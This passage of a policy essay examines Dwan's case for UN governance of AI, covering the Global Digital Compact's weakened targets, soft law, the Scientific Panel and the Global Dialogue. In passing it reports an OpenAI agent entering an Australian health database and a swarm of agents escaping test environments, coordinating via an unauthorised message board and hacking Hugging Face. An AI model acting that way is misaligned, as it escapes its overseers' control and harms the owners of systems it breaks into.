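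She then defended what the UN had done within those limits. It had held regional meetings, broadcast sessions and published the contributions it received, so anyone could see what China, the European Union or Nokia had asked for. Chris Buckridge, an internet-governance consultant, told the April seminar that the consultations had left no strong record of what people said or how it would affect the result, though he thought the zero draft showed that the co-facilitators had listened. *Looking Beyond the Global Digital Compact*, which Gaballa wrote for the Internet Society, concluded that governments had negotiated the final text with "limited input" from others.

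Published submissions show who wanted what, but not why a sentence disappeared in July. The process followed the division of labour that Dwan had recommended to the First Committee in 2018, in which outsiders help frame the problem and governments make the decisions. Many of the critics objected to that division.

### What a non-binding text gives up

Dwan also told Bellion-Jourdan that governments were moving towards non-binding texts like the Compact because these are more agile than conventions that take five years to negotiate and then last forever. She said such texts needed specific targets, so that governments know what they are measuring, and regular reviews of whether they have met those targets.

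Guruparan (2021) describes the trade-off more fully in *Influence of soft law grows in international governance*. He wrote it as a Chatham House researcher while Dwan was deputy director there, but the views are his. Governments can agree on non-binding texts, or "soft law", more easily than on treaties, and companies and campaigners can take part more easily because only states can sign treaties. Soft law is also easier to revise, which suits technology. But it lets governments avoid legal obligations on important subjects, and a collection of informal rules can become incoherent. Guruparan thinks soft law is not enough for some matters, including certain questions of international security.

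The Compact is not legally binding, so a state that ignores it risks embarrassment at most, whereas a state that ignores a treaty it has joined breaks international law, and other states can hold it accountable. The practical case for the Compact is that governments probably would not have agreed to a treaty. More than ten of them broke silence over the non-binding text, and they would hardly have accepted a binding one more easily.

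Dwan's two conditions therefore matter a great deal, and governments weakened both. The adopted Compact replaces the 2 per cent ceiling on broadband costs with an aim of affordable prices for as many people as possible, the minimum speed with a speed sufficient for meaningful use, and the 80 per cent target for basic skills with the widest possible coverage. A government can claim to be meeting these aims whatever its figures are, and nobody can calculate how far behind it is.

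The planned reviews were also scaled back. Under the zero draft, governments would have held a high-level review every two years, starting in the Assembly session that opened in September 2025. By the time Dwan spoke in Geneva, the draft provided for a single meeting, a year later than the first of those reviews, although she still described the review as periodic. The final text sets the date as the 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. Governments will then have about three years left to meet the Compact's 2030 commitments, three years after adopting it.

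Soft law can still lead to binding legislation. Guruparan gives the example of the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, a voluntary standard that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Many companies were slow to act on them, and some governments lost patience and passed binding laws, France in 2017 and Germany in 2021. National parliaments could also make parts of the Compact binding, but they would have to supply the numbers themselves.

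## Her case for governing AI globally

Dwan made her most complete argument about AI in a CNN interview at the Doha Forum in December 2024. Governments had committed under the Compact to a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI but had created neither, so she had no results to cite when explaining why such bodies should exist.

She began with development. AI might let poorer countries "leapfrog" stages that richer ones went through, for instance by modernising and automating a health service. But a country that lacks the data to train AI models, or cannot get the newest products, might fall further behind. She defined governance very broadly, as the management, regulation and use of AI, which covers both a law that companies must obey and a conversation about good practice.

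Her argument for making this governance global runs as follows:

1. AI depends on raw materials, data and developers that cross borders. It is therefore a global technology, and its governance must be global too.
2. Many governments want models and data centres of their own, but not every state can build them. Data centres also need huge amounts of energy, so countries have to collaborate.
3. The technology changes quickly and political tensions make conversation difficult. Governments therefore need regular exchanges to learn from one another, which she gave as the reason for a yearly policy dialogue at the UN.

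### From a global technology to a role for the UN

Dwan is right about the supply chains, but that doesn't mean governance must be global. Cars and telephones also contain parts from many countries, and governments regulate them mostly through national laws and trade agreements. Cross-border supply can even work against shared governance. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose arms control for AI, want Washington to deny its rivals advanced chips, which can work only if those rivals depend on foreign suppliers.

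A better reason to govern AI globally, which Dwan did not give in the interview, is that an AI system from one country can do damage in another. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) from OpenAI, an American company, had accessed a government health-statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia can secure its databases, but it does not supervise how an American company tests its agents. The centre has listed Dwan as a fellow, but Joris de Mooij wrote its articles on the UN and AI, so they are not evidence of her views.

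Her claim about capacity has strong support. The United States and China hold 90 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and the United States alone holds 75 per cent, according to PRI, a UN-backed network of investors. PRI goes too far when it concludes that the other 191 UN member states have no independent computing capability, since a tenth of that power is elsewhere. The shortage is still severe in Africa, where researchers and developers across the continent have fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, for work on local-language data, according to GeekWire's *UN digital envoy warns AI influence is concentrated* (2026), a report on a speech by Gill.

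This shortage gives poorer countries a reason to look for partners, but it gives the countries with the chips much less reason to share them. A government short of computing power can also rent it from a company or make a deal with one ally, without involving the UN. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, makes a similar leap in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). She says no single country can deal with AI, so the solution has to be multilateral, and the UN could provide it. But she then asks whether the member states will act, the difficulty Dwan's argument leaves out.

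Dwan's reasoning is more convincing as a case for what she requested, a yearly exchange that other forums, including Doha, could feed and supplement. This is far less than "governance must be global" suggests. A country outside the smaller groups needs somewhere to find out what others are doing, and nearly every state already belongs to the UN. Dwan did not propose rules that would bind the United States and China, and she did not explain why either would accept them, as a case for such rules would need to do.

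### Between techno-optimism and doom

When CNN asked what she would say to sceptics, Dwan described two debates. Techno-optimists expect AI to solve every problem and make everyone rich, happy and immortal. In what she called the "doomsday approach", AI takes control of humanity, and people may use it to make weapons of mass destruction. She said international work on the safety of the most advanced models, and on keeping them under human control, was "really critical", but people also needed to think about AI widening divides within and between societies.

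Dwan did not rank inequality against the risk of losing control of AI. The initiatives she had just praised were about advanced models, so she probably thought inequality was getting too little attention. She didn't say how likely a loss of control was, whether companies should slow down, or who would ensure humans stayed in charge. Earlier in the interview she had said that people were not yet certain of all AI's risks, which is compatible with almost any estimate of that likelihood. She spoke in favor of safety work, but her remarks don't indicate whether she thinks a catastrophe is likely.

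Her "doomsday" category also combines two risks that people can judge separately. Someone could use a capable model to help make a biological weapon even if the model had no aims of its own, so a person may worry about that and still find an AI takeover far-fetched. Diplomats now discuss both risks. On 23 September 2026, France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

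Dwan had been more specific about inequality six months before the interview. At a WSIS session on 27 May 2024, she said the draft compact dealt with the concentration of "power, of capacities and markets", according to a machine transcript, Digital Watch's *Leaders TalkX* (2024). The draft's remedies included support for open-source software and digital public infrastructure (shared systems for things like payments and identity). These were the negotiators' remedies, but she presented them with evident approval.

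Dwan did not discuss the tension between her concerns about access to technology and about weapons. Open-source software helps countries that cannot afford to build their own, and so do AI models that anyone can download. But a developer cannot recall a published model, and a government worried about weapons may want fewer people to have the most capable ones. Anyone with both concerns needs a way to reconcile them, and Dwan may have had one, since she spoke of open source in general and not of advanced models.

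Her other main worry was information integrity, meaning whether people can trust what they read and see. In the CNN interview, she said she wanted societies to become more literate about threats to it. That approach relies heavily on the public, but at the earlier WSIS session she had also mentioned redress for people harmed online and responsibilities for developers and social-media platforms.

She also told CNN that the UN would have to work much more closely with technology companies than it was used to, and that governments would have to address "market limits", which she did not specify, so that AI served the public interest. The companies have expertise that diplomats lack, as she had argued about weapons in 2018, but some of them also hold the concentrated power she wanted governments to deal with.

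### What the Scientific Panel has warned about

The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue with a single resolution in August 2025. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes them as new mechanisms for cooperation. The panel's members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. They met in February 2026 and published their first report on 1 July.

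Dwan had played down risk when she described the panel in May 2024, but Guterres told that year's AI for Good summit that his advisory body on AI had recommended a panel to conduct "independent risk and opportunity assessments" (Digital Watch, *Video message*).

The panel's work so far fits his description better, because it has focused on risk. In its first report, the panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI and its capabilities, according to IISD (2026). In September it published a brief on AI agents, which described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their testing environments that July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

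Dwan's other concerns are prominent in the report too. According to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, Guterres named three main lessons from it: the speed of AI development, the concentration of AI power, and how persuasive AI-enabled falsehoods have become. The last two are close to what she told CNN. Even the wider access to knowledge that she wanted from the panel depends partly on the panel assessing risk, because a small country has no other easy way to learn that AI agents can escape from a test.

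### A place to compare approaches

Dwan wanted the UN to complement other initiatives, not replace them. She said in Geneva that the work groups of states were doing elsewhere was "to be recommended", and that the UN would add a place where every government could hear about it. Those initiatives include the G7's Hiroshima process, the work of the OECD (whose members are mostly rich countries), and summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

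Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the first Global Dialogue, gave almost the same justification. He called the AI landscape "very, very fragmented" and said there was no place where all the discussions came together, according to eTrade for all. He wanted a "Dialogue of the dialogues", and one plenary session in Geneva took that name. Speakers were invited to share their experiences, best practices and lessons learned, according to the programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Dwan had described something similar two years earlier, but governments and the co-chairs designed the meeting, and there is no evidence that her description influenced them.

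The dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first international forum on AI to include every UN member state, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), and companies, academics and civil society also took part. At the opening, Guterres said this might be "the last generation" able to set the terms of humanity's coexistence with machines, and he named "killer robots" as his chief concern. Other speakers were more practical. Lacina Koné, who runs Smart Africa, an alliance of 42 countries and organisations, suggested that the hype around new models was obscuring what AI systems are worth to people.

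The meeting led to an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs released on 8 September under their own names. It reports areas of broad agreement, and the protection of children is one of the recurring themes, but it does not commit any government. The Stack (2026), a technology trade publication, therefore overstated the outcome when it described the UN as moving towards global AI rules.

Whether the Geneva dialogue is worth attending depends on what a government could learn elsewhere. A G7 member already hears from its peers several times a year. For most African or Pacific governments, the dialogue may be the only AI meeting in which they take part as equals, although this does not give small delegations equal influence. These governments seem to want to take part. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate in September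 2026 mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

### Speed, enforcement and the leading powers

Dwan cited the speed of AI as a reason for regular exchange, but it is also a good argument against relying on a universal forum. More than 21 months passed between the adoption of the Compact and the first Global Dialogue. The second will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, ten months after the first, and by then the models that delegates discussed in Geneva will be old. The panel can react faster, as it did with its brief on agents about two months after the Hugging Face incident, but governments still need to act on what it tells them.

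Critics also point out that neither body can enforce anything, but that is no reason to prefer the G7 or the AI summits, whose declarations are also voluntary. The more specific problem with a universal forum is that agreement is hard to reach. The Center on International Cooperation observes that including everyone gives the dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it harder to move beyond the lowest common denominator. The next co-chairs are supposed to work towards "common understandings" on priorities. This is harder than collecting experiences, and governments that were happy to describe their own policies may then begin to object to each other's.

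The most serious objection is that the countries with the most advanced AI may refuse to take part in anything stronger. At the Security Council meeting in September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This directly contradicts Dwan's view that AI's "governance must be global". China took the opposite position to Kratsios at the same meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

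American officials had taken a different tone when Dwan was defending the draft compact. At the WSIS session in May 2024, she shared the platform with Eileen Donahoe, the State Department's envoy for digital freedom. According to Digital Watch, Donahoe said that inclusion, human rights and multi-stakeholder governance could provide "a strong basis for global convergence". Donahoe was not endorsing a UN regulator either, but Dwan could reasonably have thought that Washington was open to some form of global governance. Two years later, Washington was explicitly warning against global governance.

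Kratsios's words still allow for a forum that only compares approaches, which is most of what Dwan proposed. But if the United States sees the "common understandings" that the next dialogue is meant to produce as the beginning of rules, his words leave very little room for them.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. These arrangements suggest that AI governance doesn't have to go through the UN, and Dwan never claimed that it did. Two governments that hold most of the world's computing power can settle some safety questions faster than 193 can. But a bilateral channel also gives other countries a reason to want the UN forum. Australia, for example, has no seat in the channel, even though the American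 agent entered an Australian database.

Dwan gave the CNN interview before the panel or the dialogue existed and before Washington took this position, so it shows why she wanted the two bodies but not what she thinks of them now.

### The missing fund

The third AI proposal, the fund, has made the least progress. Guterres was to submit ideas for voluntary financing during the Assembly session that ended in September 2025, according to the Compact's text in the United Nations' *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*. The August 2025 resolution created the panel and the dialogue but no fund, and it is unclear whether donors have committed money since.

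This matters more to Dwan's case than to most arguments for UN governance, because she had asked whether AI would help most of the world catch up or leave it further behind. After the Geneva meeting, Karim (2026) wrote in *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* that structural barriers were still deepening the divide. According to PRI, developing countries have made clear that they need technical assistance and a real part in developing AI, as well as access to AI tools. A yearly dialogue can help their governments write better rules, but chips, data sets and training cost money, and the Compact lets donors decide whether to provide it.
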